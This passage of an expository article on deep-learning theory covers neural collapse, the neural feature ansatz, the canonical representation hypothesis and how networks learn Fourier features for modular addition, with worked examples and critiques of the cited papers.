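The function from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(4x_1,x_2)$ gives a concrete case. Let the inputs have variance 1, and let one network see them directly while another sees the second input multiplied by 10. Each network has two trainable layers, and the other fixed matrices do nothing. The entries below are the relative weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the hidden similarity matrix:

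| What selects the solution | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| SGD noise, equal noise in both targets | 4 : 1 | 4 : 1 |
| SGD noise, second target with 16 times the noise variance | 4 : 4 | 4 : 4 |
| Weak weight decay | 4 : 1 | 4 : 10 |

The gradient penalty gives the two networks the same geometry, but that geometry depends on the noise in the targets as well as on the function. Weight decay also gives each network a unique geometry here, as in the minimum-norm results of Braun and colleagues, but that geometry depends on the units used to measure the network's inputs.

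### How far the theorem reaches

Ziyin and Chuang name seven ways in which the perfect alignment can fail:

- **Weight decay** balances the norms of the layers, which makes the hidden geometry depend on the view $Z$.
- **Gradient flow** preserves the differences between layers, so the representation depends on the starting weights.
- **Different transformations of the targets** change the shared formula, even when they are invertible. Ziyin and Chuang noted that nobody had tested this prediction.
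- **Saddles** trap a network at a low-rank version of the function.
- **Unshared information** gives one network features that the other cannot see.
- **The edge of stability** is the point at which the loss curves too sharply for the step size. If the aligned solution lies beyond it, SGD cannot stay there.
- **Errors that depend on the input** invalidate step 2 of the proof.

Many practical training runs use weight decay, so the first condition alone rules out perfect alignment in those runs. The theorem also concerns the lowest points of an approximate loss, and Ziyin and Chuang do not prove that SGD reaches those points. They take the training time to infinity first, and only then take the learning rate to zero. In the one-neuron example, the number of steps needed to remove the imbalance grows as $1/\eta^2$, so a finite run with a small learning rate can end long before the noise has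 removed the initial imbalance.

Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction on two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of digits. All pairs of layers became closely aligned, both in linear networks and in those with tanh neurons. The tanh result goes beyond what the theorem covers, though tanh networks are nearly linear when their weights are small. Large real models are much less closely aligned. Ziyin and Chuang cite a typical alignment score of around 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

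Symmetry makes the different geometries possible, and the gradient penalty selects one. Ziyin and Chuang nevertheless attribute the alignment to "symmetry alone", because all the solutions compute the same function and none is simpler than another in that sense. The linear model also makes agreement between layers unusually easy, because its middle layers only rotate the activations. A nonlinear network can use each layer to change which inputs are similar, as the XOR network did. The assumption that errors are independent of the input is just as hard to extend to classifiers. A classifier is usually less certain about some images than about others, so the size of its errors depends on the input and the averages in step 2 no longer separate.

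## What structure do the layers settle into by the end of training?

The best-known structure at the end of training is neural collapse, in which the examples of each class cluster tightly in a classifier's last hidden layer and the classes are evenly spaced. Researchers have since found related patterns in earlier layers, and the canonical representation hypothesis (CRH) is an attempt to describe them all with one set of equations.

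### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 classifiers, using three architectures and seven image datasets. They kept training after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, the error is already close to zero but the loss keeps falling. Four things happened to the last-layer activations and to the last weight matrix $W$:

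- **NC1:** The spread of the activations within each class shrank toward zero.
- **NC2:** The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long, and every pair formed the same angle, which was as wide as possible.
- **NC3:** The row of $W$ for each class lined up with the mean of that class.
- **NC4:** The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the activation.

The angle in NC2 is the widest that $C$ vectors can have when every pair is separated by the same angle. If $C$ unit vectors have cosine $c$ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is $C+C(C-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$, which is the cosine under neural collapse.

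For three classes, we can take the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and subtract their mean. The first point becomes $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, and the others have the same entries in a different order. Each has a squared length of 2/3 and an inner product of −1/3 with each of the others, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/2. The class means are 120° apart and form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. The general shape is called a simplex.

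The triangle looks the same after any reordering of the three classes. Images have no such symmetry, since cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The collapsed layer loses these resemblances but keeps the symmetry of the labels. The loss treats the labels alike if every class has the same number of examples, as in Papyan and colleagues' datasets.

### Why collapse is cheap

The usual explanation is the unconstrained-features model. It treats the last-layer activations $h_i$ as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any activations at all, and replaces the weight decay on those layers with a penalty on the activations:

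$$\min_{W,b,h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Wh_i+b,\,y_i)+\lambda_W\lVert W\rVert^2+\lambda_h\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose two examples of the same class have different activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and we replace both with their average. The usual losses are convex in the activations, so the total loss does not rise. The sum of the squared activations falls by $\tfrac12\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2$, just as the sum of squares does when weight decay merges two neurons. All examples of a class therefore have the same activations at the minimum.

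For the squared error, the even spacing follows from the minimum-norm geometry of linear networks, in which each mode contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to its strength. The bias can fit the average target. With $C$ balanced classes, the rest of the targets have $C-1$ modes of equal strength, so the similarity matrix of the class means is proportional to $I-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The class means therefore form the simplex, and the rows of $W$ have the same geometry. If the classes were unbalanced, the modes would differ in strength and the spacing would be uneven.

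*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) reports that earlier researchers proved collapse to be optimal in this model for both squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. But the model leaves out the input images and most of the network. The proofs identify the minimum of a simplified loss without showing that training reaches it, and the model can't be used to predict how the network will represent new images.

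A network's activations can collapse on the training images without collapsing on new ones, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows for a ResNet-18. The paper also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance, both on the same task and when the network was reused for another. Papyan and colleagues, by contrast, had seen test accuracy improve during the terminal phase. The worse performance on other tasks makes sense, because a layer that has erased all differences within a class can't help with a task that depends on them.

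### Earlier layers, regression and language models

Collapse also occurs in earlier layers and in regression networks. Regression targets are continuous numbers, so there are no classes to collapse, but a layer can still discard all variation that is irrelevant to the targets. Rangamani and Unal count a layer as collapsed if nearly all the variance of its activations lies in as many directions as there are targets. They then check whether the activations have the same geometry as the targets, whether the next weight matrix takes its input from the same directions, and whether a linear function of the activations predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

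The experiments used eight-layer fully connected networks that imitated the control of simulated robots, and ResNets that estimated a person's age from a photograph or a car's speed and steering angle from a driving simulation. In each case, several layers near the output met all the conditions for collapse. When several targets were versions of one quantity, the collapsed layers used fewer directions than there were targets. Collapse of this kind did not appear without weight decay.

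In regression, the collapsed geometry keeps the unequal variances and correlations of the targets. The simplex is the special case in which all directions matter equally.

Theory is less complete for earlier layers. In a multi-layer version of the unconstrained-features model, theorists have proved that collapse in every layer is optimal for two classes, but Rangamani and Unal say it is unclear whether this holds for more classes or several regression targets. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites two proofs that make more realistic assumptions, one from 2025 for wide networks trained with weight decay and a more recent one for deep regularized ResNets and transformers.

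Researchers have also adapted the definitions to language models, but the original form of collapse cannot occur in these models. The same text can have different continuations, so the training error never reaches zero. In addition, a simplex with one corner for each of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, far more than the models' hidden layers usually have.

### The neural feature ansatz

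Neural collapse describes where the activations end up. The neural feature ansatz describes the weights instead. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that a layer's weights grow along the directions that matter most for the output. If $h$ is the input to a layer with weight matrix $W$, and $f$ is the output of the whole network, the ansatz is

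$$W^\top W\;\propto\;\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_hf_i\,\nabla_hf_i^\top\right)^{s}$$

for some power $s>0$. The matrix in brackets is the average gradient outer product. It is large along directions in which a small change to $h$ has a large effect on the output.

For example, the function from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(4x_1,x_2)$ has average gradient outer product diag(16, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 16 and 1. In the balanced two-layer linear network that computes this function, both weight matrices are diag(2, 1). The product $W_1^\top W_1$ is then diag(4, 1), the square root of the average gradient outer product, so the ansatz holds with $s=\tfrac12$.

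Radhakrishnan and colleagues found support for the ansatz in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers. Their proof for deep ReLU networks relies on an independence assumption about the gradients, and it extends to every layer only if the layers are trained one at a time. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks with $L$ layers, with an exponent of $1/L$. The proof assumes gradient flow from balanced starting weights. With weight decay, networks that start unbalanced approach the same relation over time.

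They also found a simple nonlinear function for which the ansatz fails. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons computes it exactly, and its first layer has

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{average gradient outer product}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

No power of the matrix on the right is proportional to the matrix on the left. But if we add a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero, $W^\top W$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the ansatz holds exactly. The extra neuron is an auxiliary feature in Theiss and colleagues' sense, so two networks in the same symmetry orbit can differ in whether they satisfy the ansatz. In this example, weight decay would remove the extra neuron and make the ansatz fail again.

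### The canonical representation hypothesis

In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin and colleagues bring activations, gradients and weights together. Consider any weight matrix $W$ in a network, with input $h_a$ and output $h_b=Wh_a$. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to $h_a$ and $h_b$. The hypothesis concerns three matrices on each side of $W$:

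| | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | $R_a=\mathbb E[h_ah_a^\top]$ | $R_b=\mathbb E[h_bh_b^\top]$ |
| Gradients | $G_a=\mathbb E[g_ag_a^\top]$ | $G_b=\mathbb E[g_bg_b^\top]$ |
| Weights | $Z_a=W^\top W$ | $Z_b=WW^\top$ |

These matrices have a row and a column for each neuron, whereas the similarity matrix has them for each input. The CRH claims that, after training, the three matrices on each side are proportional to one another:

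$$R_a\propto G_a\propto Z_a,\qquad R_b\propto G_b\propto Z_b$$

Three pairs on each side make six relations. They mean that the activations vary most along the directions in which the loss is most sensitive, and that the weights are largest along those directions too.

The derivation starts from a balance of forces. Noisy gradient steps expand a representation, because random pushes add to its squared size on average, and weight decay contracts it. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$, an SGD step on one example changes the weights by

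$$\Delta W=\eta\,(g_bh_a^\top-\gamma W)$$

We can work out how this step changes $h_bh_b^\top$ for the same example and then average over examples. If the average no longer changes, we get

$$0=\underbrace{z\left(\mathbb E[g_bh_b^\top]+\mathbb E[h_bg_b^\top]\right)}_{\text{learning}}\;-\;\underbrace{2\gamma R_b}_{\text{weight decay}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta z^2G_b}_{\text{noise}}$$

where $z=\mathbb E\lVert h_a\rVert^2$. At a local minimum, the average step is also zero, so $\mathbb E[g_bh_a^\top]=\gamma W$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ on the right gives $\mathbb E[g_bh_b^\top]=\gamma Z_b$, and the balance becomes

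$$R_b=z\,Z_b+\frac{\eta z^2}{2\gamma}\,G_b$$

The activations now follow a mixture of the weights and the gradients. To make all three proportional, the derivation also assumes that the average of $WW^\top$ has stopped changing, which gives $zG_b=\gamma^2Z_b$. The argument for the input side is the same, with activations and gradients exchanged.

The derivation does not depend on the loss function, the activation function or the rest of the architecture. But it does assume that:

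- training uses weight decay and fresh examples at each step;
- $\lVert h_a\rVert$ and $\lVert g_b\rVert$ are about the same for every example;
- the activations and gradients arriving from other layers have settled;
- the averages of $W$, $WW^\top$ and $W^\top W$ have all stopped changing.

### When only some relations hold

Ziyin and colleagues prove a "master theorem" about how the six relations depend on one another. If two relations hold on the same side, so does the third. If all six hold, every matrix has the same strength along all the directions it uses. This follows from $R_b=WR_aW^\top$. If $R_a\propto Z_a$, then $R_b\propto Z_b^2$, and if also $R_b\propto Z_b$, the nonzero eigenvalues of $Z_b$ must all be equal. The layer then only rotates and rescales the representation.

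If just one relation holds on each side, the matrices become powers of one another. There are nine such combinations, which Ziyin and colleagues call phases by analogy with phases of matter. (Some of the power laws hold only within the directions that $W$ uses.) Four of them are:

| Relations that hold | What follows on the input side | What follows on the output side |
|---|---|---|
| $R_a\propto G_a$ and $G_b\propto Z_b$ | $R_a\propto Z_a^2$ | $R_b\propto G_b^3$ |
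| $R_a\propto Z_a$ and $G_b\propto Z_b$ | $G_a\propto Z_a^2$ | $R_b\propto G_b^2$ |
| $R_a\propto Z_a$ and $R_b\propto G_b$ | $G_a\propto Z_a^3$ | $R_b\propto Z_b^2$ |
| $G_a\propto Z_a$ and $R_b\propto Z_b$ | $R_a$ has equal strength in all directions | $G_b$ has equal strength in all directions |

When a linear network learns the function $(4x_1,x_2)$, its second weight matrix can be aligned on the input side but not on the output side. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, both targets have equally strong noise, and SGD noise has balanced the network's two layers. On the input side of the second weight matrix, $R_a$, $G_a$ and $Z_a$ are all proportional to diag(4, 1). On the output side, $R_b$ is diag(16, 1), $Z_b$ is diag(4, 1) and $G_b$ is proportional to the identity. No choice of hidden layer can make these three matrices align, because the function determines $R_b$ and the noise in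 the targets determines $G_b$. The full CRH therefore can't hold at the output of this regression task, even for a perfectly trained network. It fits balanced classification much better, because all the outputs have the same variance in that case.

### Measurements in trained networks

Ziyin and colleagues centered the activations and gradients, scaled them to length 1, and measured alignment as the correlation between the entries of two matrices. In a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, all six relations held well in the last two fully connected layers. Alignment rose above 0.7 early in training and kept rising.

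A score of 0.7 is only weak evidence that two matrices are similar. The matrices diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 1) have a correlation of 0.76, although the first scales one direction four times as much as the other and the second scales both equally. Matrices whose large entries lie on the diagonal tend to have fairly high scores with one another.

In fully connected networks, the main influences were weight decay and depth:

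- Stronger weight decay always improved the alignment. With strong decay, all six relations held in a six-layer regression network.
- With weak decay, the best relations were $R_b\propto Z_b$ and $G_a\propto Z_a$, as the theory predicts. The other relations involve matrices of very different sizes, and training may end before these come into balance.
- Later layers were better aligned than earlier ones. Once one layer was almost perfectly aligned, so were all the layers after it.
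- Layers whose activations occupied fewer directions were better aligned.

The dependence on weight decay is the most convincing of these results, because the theory predicted which relations would survive.

Ziyin and colleagues tested a language model, a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters trained on web text. For the output of each attention head, they plotted the eigenvalues of $R_b$ against those of $G_b$. The points followed a power law with an exponent of about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in all the later layers. These are the exponents in the first three rows of the table above. The alignment between activations and gradients was also higher than the alignment between different heads or between random matrices of similar rank.

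The theory does not predict which layer will have which exponent, and an exponent of 1 fits several phases. The two matrices can also have matching eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. The model was trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, whereas the derivation is for SGD.

Some measurements disagree with the theory. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, activations and gradients aligned well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones. In one fully connected network, plotting the entries of $R_b$ against those of $G_b$ gave three branches where the theory predicts one. Ziyin and colleagues take this as a sign that the length of the activations depends on their direction, whereas they had assumed the two were independent.

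### Collapse and the ansatz as special cases

Ziyin and colleagues prove that neural collapse and the CRH are equivalent in the last layer of a classifier under two conditions. For every example of a class, the network must output the same multiple of that class's one-hot vector (1 for that class, 0 for the others). The gradients at the output must also satisfy $G_b\propto I$, which the researchers found to hold well for a ResNet-18 at the end of training.

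Under the first condition, two examples of the same class have the same output, so their activations can differ only in directions that $W$ maps to zero. Under the CRH, $R_a\propto W^\top W$, so the activations do not vary in those directions and must be the same for both examples, which is NC1. Because $W$ only rotates and rescales the activations, the class means must be perpendicular and equally long, like the one-hot vectors. Subtracting the overall mean turns them into the simplex, as in the example with three classes. The argument relies heavily on the first condition, which assumes that the outputs have already collapsed, and the CRH carries this collapse back one layer.

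The feature ansatz is close to the relation $Z_a\propto G_a$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to $h_a$, the two matrices to compare are

$$\text{ansatz: }\;\mathbb E[J^\top J],\qquad\text{CRH: }\;G_a=\mathbb E\left[J^\top\,\nabla_f\ell\,\nabla_f\ell^\top J\right]$$

The CRH version corrects a defect of the ansatz by weighting each output by how strongly the loss depends on it. Suppose we multiply the second output of $(4x_1,x_2)$ by 4 and adjust the loss to compensate. Training proceeds as before and ends with the same weights, but the average gradient outer product changes from diag(16, 1) to diag(16, 16), so the ansatz can't be right in both cases. $G_a$ does not change, because it depends only on the loss.

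### Removing the permutation symmetry

Parameter symmetry seems to contribute to collapse, even though weight decay is enough to explain it in the unconstrained-features model. In their work on symmetry breaking and restoration, Ziyin and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with its permutation symmetry removed by adding fixed randomness to the model. They compared the last-layer activations of 100 images, ten from each class. Images of the same class had nearly identical activations in the ordinary network but clearly different ones in the modified network.

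Ziyin and colleagues conclude that permutation symmetry is necessary for neural collapse. This fits with the fact that weight decay and noise tend to merge interchangeable neurons, which lowers a layer's rank. But their experiment supports only the weaker claim that removing the symmetry made collapse less complete in this network. The modified network kept its class structure. Both networks had ten prominent eigenvalues, one for each class, though the gaps between them were smaller in the modified network. Adding fixed random values to remove the symmetry can also change the point toward which weight decay pulls the weights, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of symmetry.

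There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In the unconstrained-features model, we can give each neuron its own penalty strength, so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable in the training objective. NC1 still holds at the minimum, because averaging two activations of the same class still lowers the penalty. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that collapse may arise in several ways.

### Does training reach the required balance?

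The weakest point in the derivation of the CRH is the assumption that $W$ and $WW^\top$ both stop changing on average. Together, these conditions imply $\mathbb E[\Delta W\,\Delta W^\top]=0$. Since this is an average of squares, every step must be zero. With one example per step, $W$ would have to equal $g_bh_a^\top/\gamma$ for every example, so it would have rank one. Taken literally, the conditions exclude almost every useful weight matrix. Larger batches allow a higher rank, but the steps must still have no variance.

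Ziyin and colleagues consider this conflict a main reason why the CRH breaks. They expect it to be worst in early layers, where the updates have a high rank, and this agrees with the poor alignment they measured there. The derivation also tracks only how a step on one example affects that same example, leaving out the step's effect on all the others. The CRH is therefore better treated as an approximate pattern with a plausible mechanism than as a consequence of SGD.

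The theory is also limited to fully connected layers and the end of training, so it does not describe how the alignment develops. Conner-Simons (2025) reports in *How neural networks represent data* that Tomaso Poggio, the CRH paper's senior author, considers the conditions that lead to each phase a key question for future work.

The main outside test comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. (Mikhail Belkin is an author of both this paper and the original paper on the feature ansatz.) They use only the condition that the average step is zero, which gives

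$$W^\top W=\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb E[g_ah_a^\top]$$

This identity holds at any stationary point of training with weight decay, and Ziyin and colleagues use it as a step in their proof. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights better than the ansatz or the CRH's corrected version. These networks had therefore come close to a stationary point, and the loss of accuracy arose in the later steps from the identity to $Z_a\propto G_a$.

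The identity correlated poorly with the weights for most of training and became accurate only near the end. It also holds at every stationary point, good or bad, so it cannot explain why training reaches one rather than another.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a task on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and nearly all the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At this input, the output is sensitive only to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the average gradient outer product is concentrated on those two coordinates. Weight decay puts most of the weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$ instead, because the rare other inputs require the much larger term $x_3x_4$. In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the average gradient outer product was below 0.07, compared with 0.99 for the identity. Such a lopsided dataset is unusual, but whether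 the ansatz holds evidently depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the training method.

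## Why do networks trained on group operations learn Fourier features?

The symmetry of a task can shape a hidden layer, as weight decay, noise and the starting weights do. The standard test case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number $p$, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With $p=7$, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$, usually through a separate input neuron for each possible value, and gives a score to each of the $p$ candidate answers. These inputs don't indicate that 4 comes after 3, yet trained networks encode the numbers as waves. Researchers call these waves Fourier features, because Fourier analysis breaks any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies.

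### How to add with waves

The task has a shift symmetry, since adding 1 to $a$ always adds 1 to the answer. A network can build this into its hidden layer by placing the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the point $(\cos\omega a,\sin\omega a)$ with $\omega=2\pi k/p$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number. Adding 1 then turns every point by the same angle, and products of coordinates give the position of a sum:

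$$\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b=\cos\omega(a+b)$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The score of a candidate $c$ is $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer. These are the scores for 3 + 5 with $p=7$:

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
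| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer wins by only 0.38. With all three, it wins by 3.5, because the waves agree only there.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested this description by fitting a function made only of such waves to trained networks' outputs on the training pairs alone. The fitted function gave the right answer for every held-out pair, in every run and for both learning rules tested.

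### What one neuron contributes

The products require a nonlinear activation function. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on the full addition table for $p=23$. Each neuron's incoming weights ended up following a single cosine, $\cos(\omega j+\varphi)$. Its outgoing weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with twice the phase, $\cos(\omega j+2\varphi)$. If the activation function is $x^2$, such a neuron adds the following to the score of $c$, up to a constant factor:

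$$\cos^2\!\frac{\omega(a-b)}2\,\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets is useful. The other two depend on the phase $\varphi$, and they cancel when many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases, as they did in the trained network.

The factor in front does not cancel, and it produces smaller peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5 with $p=7$ and all three frequencies, the right answer, 1, scores 1.25, while 6 and 3 (which are $2a$ and $2b$ mod 7) score 0.375 and the rest score −0.5. Larger weights can widen this lead until the right answer has a probability close to 1.

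The formula is for an $x^2$ activation, but it also describes the ReLU network well. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with $x^2$ or $|x|$ after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With $x$ or $x^3$, it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. This happens because ReLU is half the sum of $x$ and $|x|$, and the contributions of $x$ cancel across phases.

They also built networks by hand with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size. The loss was practically zero with all frequencies and a full circle of phases. It rose to 1.64 on average with only one frequency, and to 4.82 when the phases covered only a fifth of the circle.

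### Grokking

If the training set contains only part of the table, a network often learns the training pairs quickly but fails on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rises to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues drew attention to this delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

The network changes gradually before the jump. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers add numbers on a circle, then used this to track training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarizes the pattern in such analyses: internal variables become more wave-like and line up with the right frequencies before test accuracy jumps.

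He and colleagues saw the same order of events in a network trained on 75% of the table for $p=23$ with strong weight decay. After about 2,200 steps, the network had memorized the training pairs, and one frequency was beginning to dominate in many neurons, with weaker ones mixed in. Test accuracy was already about 70%, but only because this architecture treats $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ alike. The network failed on every pair whose mirror image was also missing from the training set. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant ones kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay had the most influence on the weights, which shrank as test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%.

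Leaving out part of the table also breaks the shift symmetry, because shifting a training pair can produce a pair that was left out. The proofs below all assume the full table. They explain why waves form but do not cover grokking.

### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover Fourier features just because they can solve the task. The explanation for why it does begins with small weights. While all scores are close to zero, the network gives every answer about the same probability, and the gradient raises the scores of right answers relative to the average. For a neuron with activation function $x^2$, incoming weights $u$ and $v$ for the two numbers and outgoing weights $w$, this amounts to increasing

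$$E=\sum_{a,b}u(a)\,v(b)\,w(a+b)$$

After subtracting the mean from each list of weights, we can write all three lists as sums of waves. The sum runs over every pair of numbers, so products of waves with different frequencies cancel. This leaves one term per frequency, proportional to the product of the three amplitudes and to the cosine of the waves' phase mismatch.

Because each term in $E$ is a product of three amplitudes, $E$ is larger when the weight is concentrated in one frequency. Suppose each list of weights has length 1 and the phases match. If all the weight is in one frequency, $E$ is 1 in suitable units. If it is split evenly between two, $E$ is $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^3\approx0.71$. In a two-layer linear network, the corresponding terms are products of only two amplitudes, so two equally strong modes would give $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^2=1$, the same as a single mode.

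He and colleagues derived how the frequencies in a neuron evolve when both numbers use the same incoming weights. For one frequency, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the amplitudes of the incoming and outgoing weights, and let $D$ be twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. Early in training,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad\frac{dD}{dt}\approx-p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

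If the two amplitudes start equal, $D$ moves toward zero, which gives the double phase seen in the trained network. The frequencies do not affect one another at this stage, but each grows faster when its amplitudes are larger and its phases match better. For example, suppose that two frequencies each have matching phases and $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$, and that one is 1.25 times as strong as the other. When the stronger one has grown tenfold, it is 3.5 times as strong as the other, and after hundredfold growth it is 26 times as strong. A small advantage in the random starting weights therefore decides which frequency the neuron ends up with.

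The spread of phases also comes from the starting weights. Training ties each neuron's outgoing phase to its incoming phase but does not favor any incoming phase. In the limit of many neurons, phases that start evenly spread stay evenly spread.

The proofs assume the activation function $x^2$, gradient flow and tiny starting weights, and they cover only the early stage of training. The proof that phases align also assumes that each neuron starts with a single frequency. The proof that one frequency comes to dominate allows several per neuron but assumes they start with equal amplitudes, so the one with the best-matched phases dominates. With ReLU, neurons also have weak components at multiples of the main frequency, and their strength falls off as the inverse square of the multiple.

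### Alternating gradient flows

Neurons also influence one another, because each one that grows changes the errors left for the rest. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this into an algorithm that approximates the training of two-layer networks from very small weights. At first, all neurons are dormant, which means that their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. The utility of a dormant neuron measures how well its output $f_i$ matches the current error:

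$$\mathcal U_i=\mathbb E_x\left[f_i(x)\cdot r(x)\right],\qquad r(x)=y(x)-f_{\text{active}}(x)$$

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Each dormant neuron turns toward a direction with higher utility. It also grows, but much more slowly than it turns, so the loss stays on a plateau.
2. The first neuron to reach a set size becomes active.
3. The active neurons adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further. The loss drops to a new level.
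4. The remaining error defines a new utility for the dormant neurons, which continue from their current weights, and the cycle repeats. It ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encoded each number $a$ by shifting a fixed list of $p$ values $a$ places. Some frequencies in the list are stronger than others. They proved that utility is highest for a neuron whose weights follow single cosines at the strongest frequency. The maximum is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength $s$. Once a group of at least six neurons has learned this frequency, it no longer contributes to the utility, and the next strongest takes its place. The remaining loss is the sum of $s^2/p$ over the frequencies not yet learned.

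Their example has $p=20$ and a list made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at the frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The formulas give:

| Frequency learned | Strength | Loss before | Loss after | Lower bound on the time of the drop (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

The time bounds assume that dormant neurons turn instantly. In the experiment, a network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in this order. Its neurons split into one group per frequency, with different phases within each group. A numerical run of the algorithm closely matched the network's training.

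The analysis assumes the activation function $x^2$, a list with mean zero and vanishingly small starting weights. It also assumes that a whole group of neurons activates at once, whereas the algorithm activates them one by one. The only networks for which Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to gradient flow are diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For modular addition, the evidence that the algorithm matches gradient flow comes from simulations.

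If every number has its own input neuron, all frequencies are equally strong and this rule gives no order. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, prove that the random initial weights then determine the order, at least in a network with complex-valued weights whose neurons multiply their two inputs directly. For each pair of a neuron and a frequency, there is a time at which the neuron would become large at that frequency if nothing else interfered. We go through the pairs from the earliest time to the latest and accept a pair if neither its neuron nor its frequency is already in an accepted pair. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, the network learns exactly the accepted pairs, in this order, and each one lowers the squared error by the same amount. For real weights, Yarotsky and colleagues have only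 a conjecture, in which each frequency goes through several stages.

### From waves to other groups

The order of the two numbers does not matter in modular addition, but order does matter in many other groups. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. In such groups, irreducible representations take the place of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if the matrices cannot be split into smaller blocks. For modular addition, these matrices are single complex numbers, $e^{2\pi ika/p}$, whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine. One irreducible representation of the triangle's group consists of the 2 × 2 matrices for its rotations and reflections.

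*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about concentration to every finite group. The quantity $E$ now has one term per irreducible representation, built from three coefficient matrices. The paper proves that, with probability one, each neuron of a two-layer network converges to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). Every other resting point is either a saddle that gradient flow almost surely escapes or a point it can reach only from exceptional starting weights. The surviving coefficient matrices have rank one, so each neuron depends on the group's matrices along only one pair of directions.

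The theorem assumes:

- the activation function $x^2$ and the complete table for the group;
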